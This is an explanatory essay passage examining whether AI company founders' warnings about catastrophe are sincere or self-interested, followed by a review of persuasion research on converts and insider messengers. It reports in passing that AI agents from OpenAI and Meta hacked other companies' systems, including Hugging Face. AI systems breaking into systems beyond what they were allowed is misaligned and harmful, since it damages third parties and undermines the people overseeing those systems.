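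Hubinger and Marks partly answer the worry about researchers who leave. They had no resignation to justify, they still had access to current work, and they took some risk by contradicting the reassurances a company normally gives before it sells shares to the public. If Coxon had invented his colleagues' fears to make his resignation look noble, senior colleagues probably would not have agreed with him in public.

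But they also chose to speak, and Anthropic employees who thought Coxon was exaggerating may have preferred to say nothing. A larger group gives a better idea of what employees who stay think. In July 2026, according to Nolan, more than 1,300 employees of the leading AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow the automation of AI research, so concern went well beyond a few departing employees. But someone might want a way to slow down without thinking extinction was likely, so not every signature counts as support for Coxon's warning.

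Surveys avoid some of these problems because they include people who have not volunteered an opinion. Nolan cites a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The figure was 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI. Only about 17% of the researchers invited replied, so this sample may be biased too. But most respondents did not work at the companies Coxon criticised, and their typical answer was not far from Hubinger's. This suggests that the fear Coxon revealed was much less of a secret than it sounded, and that his post showed more about how openly people at the companies would admit to it.

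## Founders who warn about the technology they sell

Jacob Coxon gave up his chance of owning Anthropic shares when he resigned to warn the public. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down that same month and kept his job and his shares. Anthropic's initial public offering in November 2026 was the largest on record and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026).

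A warning can help a founder in one way and hurt in another, so what each founder stands to gain matters when judging whether the warning is a sales pitch.

### What a founder can gain or lose by warning

A person has an interest in a claim if other people believing it would make them better or worse off, whether or not it is true. Founders' interests include money, a strong position against competitors, a good reputation and influence over regulation. These can conflict, since a slower industry might reduce a company's sales but protect its lead.

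In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees. He also proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that their governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself only to giving evaluators this access.

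| Interest | How the essay could hurt Amodei | How it could help him |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Investors might pay less for shares in a company that plans to slow down | Investors might pay more for a technology that sounds so powerful |
| Market position | Anthropic would release new models more slowly | If everyone slowed down, the leading companies would keep their lead |
| Reputation | Opponents would accuse him of exaggerating | He would look like the responsible builder |
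| Influence over regulation | New rules would bind Anthropic too | Lawmakers might start from his proposals |

Even specialists were unsure how such warnings would affect a company financially. Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* reported that the banks handling the IPO might lower its valuation or postpone it. But John Coffee, a securities law expert at Columbia Law School, pointed out that once the regulator accepts a company's account of its risks, the company is less exposed to fraud claims from investors if disaster strikes.

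The essay clearly did not ruin the sale, but nobody knows what the shares would have fetched without it. Before the sale, newspapers reported that Anthropic hoped for a valuation of about $2 trillion, and it got $1.5 trillion. The essay might have contributed to the shortfall, but WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq, an index dominated by technology companies, had fallen more than 11% since early October. Anthropic also sold its shares above the price range it had first proposed.

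Anthropic's seven founders sold about $2 billion of their own shares in the company's IPO. They also plan to give away 80% of their equity, a pledge worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). These figures imply that together they owned about $140 billion, or $20 billion each on average, and would keep about $4 billion each. If they carry out the pledge, personal greed becomes a less likely motive, but they still need the company to succeed in order to give away that much money.

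### The case for suspicion

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the term *criti-hype* for criticism that accepts an industry's boasts but treats them as reasons for fear instead of hope. For example, a warning that social media companies can control our minds roughly repeats what those companies tell advertisers. A Vice podcast episode with Vinsel, *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, extends the idea to AI. According to its introduction, people claim that a technology could ruin us all "when they're selling something". Vinsel's original targets were mostly academics and journalists, but a founder who warns the public about their own technology is both boasting and criticizing.

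In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that in only four years AI models had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. He meant this as a reason for governments to hurry, but it could also serve as an advertisement for his company, Anthropic, which sells a popular coding tool.

A claim about a product's power is hype only if it is exaggerated. Hugging Face detected the July 2026 attack on its systems about a week before OpenAI announced that its AI was responsible, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Hugging Face therefore had evidence of what the agents could do that did not come from OpenAI. This evidence supports warnings about hacking much more strongly than warnings about extinction.

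Founders may also want rules that would hurt their rivals. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made this accusation in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, borrowing the economist Bruce Yandle's story of Baptists and bootleggers. Baptists supported bans on alcohol sales for moral reasons, while bootleggers supported them because they profited from selling alcohol illegally. Andreessen compared chief executives who call for AI regulation to the bootleggers, because regulation could protect them from start-ups and free software. He invests in start-ups, so he had a financial interest too.

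Regulation can favour large companies even when the same rules apply to everyone. Suppose a safety law costs every AI company $50 million a year. Rai reports in *Anthropic IPO* that Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached $81 billion by the end of October 2026, so the law would cost it about 0.06% of revenue. A competitor with $1 billion in revenue would pay 5%.

Amodei has tried to avoid this problem, at least for the smallest companies. Lawfare notes that he repeatedly asks lawmakers to reduce the burden on companies not working at the frontier. Anthropic's proposed rules apply above certain thresholds, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Developers above those thresholds would have to publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days and hire an evaluator with no financial ties to the developer.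 A small start-up would be exempt, but a company just big enough to challenge Anthropic would not, so Andreessen's criticism still partly applies.

Warnings can also make the speaker look like the person who should build the technology. Quartz wrote that an essay Amodei published in January 2026 read partly as a "positioning statement". By Amodei's account, a reputation for caution also helps Anthropic hire people its competitors want. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says that many recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He hopes this will pressure competitors into copying the practice, and it may well do so.

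Dave Karpf has spent years analysing technology executives' manifestos. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely. But he points out that Anthropic was winning that competition while it prepared its IPO and told investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. He doubts that the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, even if its leaders mean well.

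### Maria Farrell on repentant insiders

In *The Prodigal Tech Bro* (2020), the writer Maria Farrell described technology executives who suddenly see their former employers as toxic and reinvent themselves as experts on taming them. Newspapers, publishers and think tanks welcome these executives. Farrell thought most of these men were well-meaning, but questioned why they received so much attention and money, and why people listened to them before critics who had raised concerns earlier.

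In the biblical parable, the prodigal son wastes his inheritance, ends up destitute and goes home to beg for work as a servant. Farrell (2020), in *Story ate the world. I'm biting back*, argues that the executives move from a prestigious job to moral authority without a similar fall, without much remorse, and without making room for people who did the right thing all along. Boffo Socko's *Read The Prodigal Techbro (The Conversationalist)* (2020) quotes Farrell's example of Nighat Dad, who defends online freedom and privacy for women and dissidents in Pakistan.

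Farrell also worried about incentives. Nielsen (2025), in *The Prodigal Techbro*, quotes her asking why anyone would do the right thing from the beginning if they can take the money first and later turn their status into a new career. Someone who plans to criticise an industry may even be wise to work in it for a few years, because reporters will take the criticism more seriously.

Geoffrey Hinton fits parts of Farrell's description, and Margaret Mitchell made a similar complaint about his timing. Amodei fits it less well. He and his co-founders left OpenAI because they doubted it would develop AI safely, but they then built the same technology at a new company, and he has never claimed to regret building AI.

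Still, founders attract the same attention, and Farrell thought insiders also limit which solutions people consider. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". In his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he warned against "doomerism", which he associated with thinking about AI's risks in a quasi-religious way. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who is more worried than Amodei, objects in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that this lowers the status of anyone much more concerned than Amodei. Some of those people were warning about AI long before Anthropic existed.

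One of Farrell's readers replied that the parable of the prodigal son supports the opposite view, since the father tells the dutiful brother not to resent his brother's welcome. Farrell's complaint about fairness is still reasonable. But people who come late to a cause can be right about it, and former executives can describe decisions that outside critics could only guess at, so a reporter could interview both the executives and the critics.

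Vinsel has criticised academics for a similar misuse of attention. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises his 2024 complaint that many of them condemn the harms of technology in public, then study fashionable inventions that have not yet harmed anyone. AI catastrophe is an extreme case of a harm that has not happened. But whether it deserves attention now depends partly on whether people could still stop it once it began, and we cannot judge that from the motives of those who warn about it.

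### Fears that came before the products

Several founders warned about AI years before they had anything to sell. In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He helped found OpenAI that December, almost seven years before it released ChatGPT. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said in 2011 that he considered AI the greatest risk of this century.

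Amodei dates his work on AI's risks to 2016, five years before Anthropic was founded. The paper he cites, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, is mostly about accidents, such as a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because it was not instructed to be careful. The paper is good evidence that he took safety seriously early, but it was not a warning about extinction.

The dates make it unlikely that founders invented the fear to sell chatbots, but they could have had other reasons to express it. OpenAI began as a nonprofit that needed donors and researchers, and worry about what Google might do with AI helped persuade Elon Musk to fund it.

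Some of Amodei's proposals would also be expensive for Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him arguing that states should be free in most areas to pass stricter laws than the federal government, and that obeying AI legislation should not protect companies from being sued. A company that wanted a law mainly for its own benefit would usually ask for one national rule that overrode stricter state laws, and for immunity for companies that followed it.

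However, a founder gives up little by proposing rules that are unlikely to become law. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump had already rejected a slowdown in September. Amodei could therefore have asked for strict rules without expecting to have to follow them, though he also risked annoying a government that could make life difficult for his company.

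In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, Ojha rejects the suspicion that Amodei wants to protect his market position, and sees him as someone close to the technology who feels obliged to describe what is coming. That may be right, but it is hard to judge sincerity from an essay, because a good writer can sound sincere about almost anything. Founders' actions when caution becomes expensive are better evidence.

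### Altman's warnings and OpenAI's conduct

OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to stop competing with another project and help it if that project was careful, had good intentions and came close to building human-level AI first. OpenAI has not done this for anyone. It could reply that no competitor has met the conditions, but the charter left that judgment to OpenAI.

Altman's position on regulation has changed more visibly. In May 2023 he asked the United States Senate to create an agency to license the most powerful AI models. He also said that he owned no equity in OpenAI, so any self-interest was more likely to involve power or reputation than shares. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before companies released powerful AI would be "disastrous". The change suited OpenAI's business, which by then had far more to lose from delays. It was also consistent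 with a sincere belief that the United States had to stay ahead of China, which was the main subject of the hearing.

OpenAI accepted some delays in 2026. Axios reported in August that the company had paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. In September it paused training of its latest models, according to the Associated Press. On 28 September it halted the rollout of its new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's list of incidents.

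Withholding a product costs a company sales, so it is much better evidence of concern than a speech. But OpenAI acted each time after an incident or a worrying test result. A company whose software has just broken into another business would have good reasons to stop even if its chief executive feared only lawsuits and regulators. The pauses are therefore strong evidence that OpenAI recognised an immediate problem, but weaker evidence of what Altman believes about extinction.

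Altman also put off selling shares to the public, but he gave up very little by waiting. On the day Amodei's September essay appeared, he told Fortune that OpenAI would not list in 2026, because everything happening with safety made it "an ill-advised moment to go public". Hindustan Times called this a dig at Anthropic, since OpenAI had already indicated that it was unlikely to be ready before 2027. Later that month Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion in new funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

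### Anthropic's broken pledge and its later delays

Anthropic's founders promised from the start to slow down when safety required it. According to a magazine profile reproduced on Readwise, the promise had become awkward by early 2025, when Anthropic was rushing to release a new model to keep up with competitors and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $60 billion. By the IPO, the valuation had grown about 25 times.

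In 2023 Anthropic formally pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It removed that pledge in February 2026, a month after Amodei published a long essay on the dangers of AI. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

A suspicious reader would say that the promise lasted only until keeping it might hurt the company. Anthropic's defenders could answer that if one careful company stops, a less careful one takes its place. This may be true, but any company in the race could say it, and Coxon's complaint was that companies in this position keep racing. A promise that depends on being well ahead also gives the public little protection when competition is closest, which is probably when companies are most tempted to neglect safety.

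Amodei's September essay did not restore the pledge. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) says that he agreed with Coxon about almost everything except what to do. It calls the embedded evaluators a serious measure that no other company then had, but points out that letting others watch is different from slowing down. Any real slowdown depended on other companies and governments. Amodei wrote that a coordinated approach would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Competitors may refuse a slowdown on any other terms, but a company in the lead would also prefer these terms.

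Amodei also had to explain why he had not wanted to slow down earlier. He wrote that the idea "made little sense" in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones available then. Yoshua Bengio, who signed the petition for a pause that year, evidently disagreed. Amodei's explanation is plausible, but he also changed his mind when Anthropic had much more to gain from halting its competitors' progress.

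Anthropic kept its promise about evaluators. In October it agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, assess its models and safety practices, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*. In November METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with the help of AI. This finding might alarm regulators and also encourage investors to buy shares.

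On 30 November, eleven days after the shares began trading, Amodei announced that Anthropic would also slow down on its own. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models and moved early training of its next model from November to January. It would also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model in research on future models. Amodei said the delays had been costly.

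These measures partly answer Infobae's objection, because Anthropic did not wait for its competitors to agree. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that no safety incident prompted the training delay, which distinguishes it from OpenAI's pauses. According to Mathur, Amodei considers six weeks substantial when the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. The founders still owned nearly all of their shares, so they would lose money if investors disliked the news. UNN notes that the share price had already fallen below the IPO price of $83 the week before.

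But the measures fall short of Amodei's own advice. He recommends waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successors, while Anthropic waits only 14. UNN attributes the gap to pressure from investors and competitors. The delay may also partly serve Anthropic's business interests, since the company is using the time to protect its models from theft. Mathur reports that Anthropic has also repaired over 18,000 security flaws in its own systems, which any software company with valuable secrets would want to do.

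Amodei claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead to act on its principles. Mowshowitz thinks this is only sometimes true, and that circumstances sometimes force the company's decisions in ways outsiders cannot see. The record since February fits the view that Anthropic slows down when it is ahead but is reluctant to promise to do so when it is not. A frightened founder who believes that a careful company must stay in front might act this way, and so might one who mainly wants to win.

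The company's finances will probably make caution harder. According to Rai, Anthropic has nearly $900 billion in computing commitments and made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026. It will need enormous sales to meet those commitments, whatever Amodei believes. Observer notes that Google and Nvidia, which each agreed to buy $10 billion of shares alongside the IPO, could also sell more computing services and chips if Anthropic expands quickly. Their shares generally carry no votes, but Anthropic depends on such companies for computing services and chips as well as money.

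### Zuckerberg's different position

Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta, which has spent heavily on developing advanced AI. In 2017 he said that people who talked up doomsday scenarios were "pretty irresponsible". In 2025 he wrote that superintelligence was in sight and acknowledged new safety concerns, but he wrote mostly about what people could do with it. If warnings were simply good advertising for the technology, he would have a reason to make them too.

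Zuckerberg's position has changed little since. ETV Bharat reported that in September 2026 he implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. According to KTVU, Meta had disclosed in August that Muse hacked another company during a test, and blamed a misconfiguration. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, however, has warned that people could lose control of self-improving AI.

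This comparison counts against the simplest version of the suspicious reading, but Zuckerberg's interests differ from Amodei's. Meta makes most of its money from advertising, so it depends less on customers believing its models are uniquely powerful. It has released some models for anyone to download, which strict rules could make difficult. And if the industry slowed down while Anthropic and OpenAI were ahead, Meta might find it harder to catch up.

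Self-interest can explain Amodei's warnings and Zuckerberg's reassurances equally well, so that explanation is poor evidence that either man is insincere.

### Acts that would separate the two readings

A founder can gain from a claim that is true, as the radiologists who discovered child abuse did. If having an interest in a claim were enough to refute it, we would have to reject both Amodei's view that AI is seriously dangerous and the opposite view of anyone who profits from faster development, but these views cannot both be false. Alberto avoids this problem by taking Amodei's concerns at face value and looking for weaknesses in his plan, which readers can do without knowing Amodei's motives.

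Motive matters when a founder asks to be trusted on things outsiders cannot check, such as how a model behaved in an internal test. As with resignations, the best evidence of sincerity is an act that an insincere person would be unlikely to perform. By this standard, Musk's reply to Amodei's September essay is very weak evidence. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that he wrote "Dario is right" without backing any specific policy, and that his company, xAI, had raised $20 billion to speed up its development of AI. Musk also signed the 2023 petition for a six-month pause in the same month he incorporated xAI.

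If a company that was behind slowed down alone, that would be much stronger evidence that its founder's warnings were sincere, because the company would have no lead to protect. Refusing to slow down would be weaker evidence of insincerity, since a sincere founder might believe that falling further behind would leave AI to more reckless people.

A founder could also let someone outside the company block its models. Amodei wants regulators to be able to block dangerous models before release and before companies use them internally. Anthropic could give its outside evaluators a similar veto by contract without waiting for Congress. At present the evaluators can publish their conclusions, and Anthropic has promised not to remove findings merely because they are unfavourable, but the evaluators cannot prevent a launch.

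Lobbying is another test of sincerity, because companies can ask for strict rules in public and work against them in private. If Anthropic's lobbyists used money and political favours to defend liability and stricter state laws, that would be hard to explain as advertising, since most customers would never hear about it. Amodei's essays would look much less sincere if the lobbyists quietly tried to weaken the same proposals.

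One test will come in January. Amodei has said Anthropic will delay training again if he is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. A second delay would hurt Anthropic more than the first, because shareholders are already nervous and competitors will have had longer to catch up. An on-time start would be harder to interpret, since the safeguards might really be ready. In that case, the evaluators' published opinion of the safeguards would be more useful than Amodei's own statements.

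## Do audiences believe insiders more?

Giving up shares or delaying a product can be good evidence of sincerity, but it persuades only people who notice it and take it as a sign of sincerity. Psychologists have run experiments on how audiences judge speakers since the mid-twentieth century, mostly on topics such as crime, alcohol and food. Research on warnings about AI is much newer, and there is much less of it.

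Millions of people may see a warning without changing their minds, and people who accept it may never ask their government to do anything. Claims about attention, belief and political action therefore each need separate evidence.

### Arguing against one's own interest

In 1966 the psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams tested whether a disreputable speaker could become persuasive by arguing against his own interest. Participants read a statement, attributed to either a convicted criminal or a prosecutor, that called for stronger or weaker law enforcement. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for weaker enforcement, but he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger enforcement. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion*, a textbook chapter, uses the experiment to illustrate why people trust speakers who have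 nothing to gain.

A criminal would obviously prefer lenient courts, but an AI founder could gain or lose by warning about catastrophe. Readers who think that warnings scare off customers will see Dario Amodei as speaking against his own interests, like the criminal who asks for tougher courts. Readers who think that warnings advertise the product will see him as serving his interests, like the prosecutor who asks for more power. We cannot use the experiment to predict how an audience will react to Amodei until we know which of these it believes.

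Jacob Coxon's financial interest was easier to judge, because he left Anthropic before any of his shares there had vested. The result may also matter more for someone like him than for Geoffrey Hinton. Arguing against his own interest helped the criminal because people had no other reason to trust him, whereas Hinton's prizes already gave people a reason to trust Hinton.

*Conversion Messages and Attitude Change* (Lyons, Hasell and colleagues, 2019) reviews similar research on politicians. Politicians who say something that damages their own party seem more credible than those who repeat the party line, and this tends to hold whatever the listener's politics. An employee who criticises his company is in a roughly similar position, though voters know much more about a party's aims than about an AI company's.

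### Whether people trust converts

Levine and Valle (1975), in *The convert as a credible communicator*, asked participants to judge a message against drinking. Some learned that the speaker was a former alcoholic, and others that the speaker had never drunk. In one version, the former alcoholic used the same impersonal words as the lifelong teetotaller, so only the speaker's history differed.

Participants rated the former alcoholic and the message more favourably, and considered the message more persuasive. The ratings were higher still when the former alcoholic told the story in the first person, and also when the speaker had once drunk far more than the participants did, which may help explain why newspapers like to present AI pioneers as repentant. But participants who call a message persuasive have not necessarily changed their minds. A former alcoholic has also lived through the harm,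 whereas converts such as Hinton and Yoshua Bengio have not lived through an AI catastrophe. The experiment cannot separate the effect of converting from the effect of experience.

Lyons and colleagues used a real convert. Mark Lynas, a British environmentalist, had campaigned against genetically modified (GM) crops before he announced at a farming conference in 2013 that he had been wrong. In 2017 the researchers showed excerpts from his speech to 727 American adults, whom they divided at random into three groups:

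- One group watched Lynas describe the benefits of GM crops, with no mention of his earlier opinion.
- Another watched him list what he used to believe, call those beliefs myths, and describe the same benefits.
- The last group also heard how he changed his mind. He had realised that he accepted the science on climate change while ignoring it on GM crops, and had then read more of the research.

Both conversion versions led people to rate the arguments as stronger, by about 0.28 points on a seven-point scale. Neither version significantly raised ratings of Lynas's credibility, which covered his honesty, sincerity and expertise. Hearing the full story of the conversion made no further difference. Lyons and colleagues concluded that conversion works by making the arguments seem better, not because people treat it as a costly signal of the speaker's honesty.

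The effect was small. The conversion versions made the arguments seem stronger, which shifted attitudes to GM crops by about a fifth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely people's answers vary. Their estimated influence by other routes was slightly negative, so the published coefficients imply a smaller total effect, between about a ninth and a sixth of a standard deviation.

The evidence that the arguments persuaded participants is also weaker than it looks. Participants gave their opinions of GM crops before they rated the arguments, so people who already liked the crops may have rated the arguments generously. One question asked whether an argument had helped them feel confident about GM crops, which is nearly the same as asking their attitude. The conversion versions also raised and answered objections, which the first version did not, and audiences generally find messages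 that do this more persuasive. A lifelong supporter of GM crops who answered the same objections might have been just as persuasive as Lynas, but the experiment did not include one.

The finding about credibility is more reliable because it comes from a direct comparison of randomly chosen groups. However, 54% of the people who saw the first version thought that Lynas had changed his mind, compared with over 90% in the other two groups. Some may have guessed this because the opening title introduced him as the author of books on climate change. If conversion does make a speaker more credible, this belief in the first group would have hidden part of the effect.

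Lyons and colleagues cite an older experiment with a different result. In this 1973 study by Dutton, speakers who abandoned their organisation's position seemed more trustworthy than those who defended it, and changed more minds. The subject may matter. Fewer than one in five of those who watched Lynas considered genetic modification very or extremely important, so they may have cared little about what he had given up by switching sides.

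Lynas also moved from fear to reassurance, while Hinton and Bengio moved the other way. Lyons and colleagues warn that a change toward fear might affect audiences differently. If their conclusion still applies to such a change, Bengio's explanation of how GPT-4 altered his forecast would persuade people more than the fact that he changed his mind.

### When the speaker matters and for how long

Audiences do not always pay much attention to who is speaking. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, gave people a message with either two or six arguments from a likable or an unlikable speaker. Among people who expected to discuss the topic at a later session, six arguments changed opinions more than two did, and the speaker's likability made no difference. People who expected to discuss a different topic responded to likability instead, and the number of arguments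 hardly affected them.

The result concerns likability rather than expertise, but it suggests that people who only glance at a headline are the most likely to rely on a label such as "godfather of AI", because they have little reason to work through the argument. Legislators who have to question witnesses have more reason, although they also have limited time and may use a witness's reputation to decide whom to invite.

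The influence of a trusted speaker may also fade. In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave students articles on several current questions and varied the supposed source. One article, on whether engineers could build an atomic submarine, was attributed to either J. Robert Oppenheimer or Pravda, the Soviet newspaper. At first the students discounted the articles attributed to untrustworthy sources. Four weeks later they had begun to separate the content from the source, so those articles had gained influence and the ones attributed to trustworthy sources had lost some.

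If the same thing happens with AI, people may remember the warning that it could kill everyone and forget whether they heard it from a Nobel laureate or a film. An insider's authority would then be less valuable in the long term, but attacks on the person who gave the warning would also do less to weaken it.

### What Americans think of AI scientists and executives

AI insiders start at a disadvantage compared with doctors and climate scientists. Walter, Ophir and colleagues surveyed a nationally representative panel of American adults between 2023 and 2025 for *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (2025). They asked whether scientists are credible, prudent and unbiased, whether they correct their mistakes, and whether their work benefits people. Respondents rated AI scientists lower overall than both climate scientists and scientists in general.

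The difference came mainly from perceived prudence, particularly a belief that AI science is causing unintended consequences. The low rating is hard to interpret because someone who thinks AI researchers are careless may distrust everything they say, or may readily believe a researcher who resigns and says the others are careless. Walter and colleagues asked about AI scientists as a group, so their results cannot show how people see dissenters.

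Other surveys confirm that the worry is common. Eom, Mackey and colleagues surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025 for *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Almost 70% agreed at least somewhat that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes. About 49% thought AI was very or extremely risky for society, but only 24% thought it was that risky for themselves. Democrats, Republicans and independents gave nearly the same answers about society. Walter and colleagues likewise found that political ideology predicted opinions of climate science much better than opinions of AI. AI insiders can therefore still address both parties, which has become difficult for climate scientists in the United States.

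Company executives face more open distrust. In July 2023 YouGov polled 1,001 American voters for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution about AI. Axios' *Exclusive poll* reported that 82% did not trust technology executives to regulate AI. The figure is old, and it measures trust in executives as regulators, not belief in their warnings. In the same poll, 86% thought that AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe, so most of those who distrusted the executives must have shared a fear that several executives had expressed.

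A newer survey found milder distrust, though its question was different. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports answers from about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. In June 2025, 42% believed AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% believed they did.

Distrust of executives can make their warnings more alarming. If a company says its product may be dangerous, people who distrust the company have reason to worry about both the danger and whether the company will handle it responsibly.

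### Tests of messages about AI

*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an online experiment with 2,142 Americans. Some participants read a text, from either a scientist or a news outlet, saying that AI would help or harm the environment. A control group read nothing. Everyone then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (most negative) to 100. The table gives the difference in rating from the control group, whose average was 8.5.

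| Message | From a scientist | From a news outlet |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps the environment | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI harms the environment | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The messenger hardly affected people's opinions, although the content changed them a great deal. Scientists did better than the news outlet on only one of the many outcomes, a preference for refrigerators that use AI, and with so many comparisons this could easily be chance. Brodeur and colleagues mention an earlier British experiment on home heating with a similar result.

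Insiders may still have an advantage. The news outlet was reporting what scientists had found, so both versions relied on scientific authority. Neither messenger had built the technology or given up anything to speak, and neither stood to profit. The subject was energy use, which journalists can check more easily than a forecast of extinction.

None of these experiments varied who delivered a warning of AI catastrophe. Such a test would be simple to design. Researchers could show everyone the same warning but tell different participants that it came from a Nobel laureate, an engineer who had given up shares, a chief executive or a philosopher. They could then ask how likely a catastrophe seemed and whether participants would support a particular law, and repeat the questions a month later. They would need about 1,600 people for each messenger to reliably detect a difference of five percentage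 points between two messengers when opinion is fairly evenly split.

Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which AI risks would make Americans sign a petition or contact a representative. In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 people. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. This kept people from calling everything important.

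Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about extinction did worst overall and came last or second to last in most demographic groups. People aged 18 to 24 ranked them slightly higher, at fourth of six. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death and struggle to relate to a danger nobody has experienced.

This is good evidence that extinction was a poor theme for a petition in 2025, but the test has limits. The scores are relative, so one theme had to finish last even if all six would have moved people to act. Three short messages may not make the best case for taking extinction seriously. Participants said which message they found compelling, but nobody checked whether they would have signed anything. The messages also had no named speakers, so the test cannot show whether Hinton or Coxon would have improved the result.

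The other test used a live speaker, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who spoke at Harvard in March 2026 about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He talked for 13 minutes, then discussed objections with Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department for 35 minutes and took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the audience's views before and after the event.

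Of about 180 people who came, 89 completed both surveys. They estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies could develop it largely unimpeded, and their average estimate rose from about 51% to 57%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it, and the other 54 gave the same answer both times. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Among the ten who called themselves experts, nobody raised it and two lowered it.

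People who attend such a talk are not typical. Before Soares spoke, 93% of them agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of voters in a 2023 poll. The study had no control group, and some people may have raised their answers because they knew what the speaker hoped to hear. Soares also co-wrote the study of his own talk. Kestin and Soares acknowledge the self-selection and the social pressure.

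The pattern among newcomers is still plausible, since people with no settled opinion have more room to change. But Soares brought both his arguments and his standing as an author and specialist to the talk, so the survey cannot show which changed people's minds. An hour of discussion is also very different from a social media post.

### Why Coxon's post spread so far

In September 2026, far more people saw Coxon's resignation post than had seen similar posts by better-known researchers (figures in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*).

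| Who | Position | Date | Views | Period counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | Led alignment work at OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million | Not stated |
| Mrinank Sharma | Headed a safeguards team at Anthropic | February 2026 | About 1 million | 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon | Pretraining researcher at Anthropic | September 2026 | Over 100 million | "Within days" |

These counts all come from one Fortune article, whose journalists used generative AI as a research tool, although an editor checked the facts. The counts also cover different periods, which makes the comparison unfair to Sharma. But Coxon's total was about 16 times Leike's and 100 times Sharma's, so even a large error would probably leave him first. Lichtenberg overstates the evidence when he treats the views as more than 100 million accounts with an opinion, because a view means only that the post appeared on someone's screen.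 The same person can produce several views, and many people scroll past without reading.

The comparison is only loosely a natural experiment, because the cases differed in much more than the speaker's rank. Leike mainly criticised OpenAI's priorities, while Coxon wrote about extinction, although Lichtenberg calls their posts nearly identical. Sharma's letter was too vague to compare closely with either.

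Coxon's colleagues Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks also confirmed his account, and Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called it "broadly accurate". This gave reporters a second story and made it harder to dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled junior employee. But confirmation cannot be the whole explanation, since Sam Altman had also said publicly that Leike was right. Coxon's colleagues may also have replied partly because his post was already spreading.

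Recent events probably helped. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face two months earlier, and more than a thousand employees of AI companies had since signed a letter about slowing down. People judge a danger partly by how easily they can think of an example, and the attack gave them one. Leike and Sharma had no comparable event to point to.

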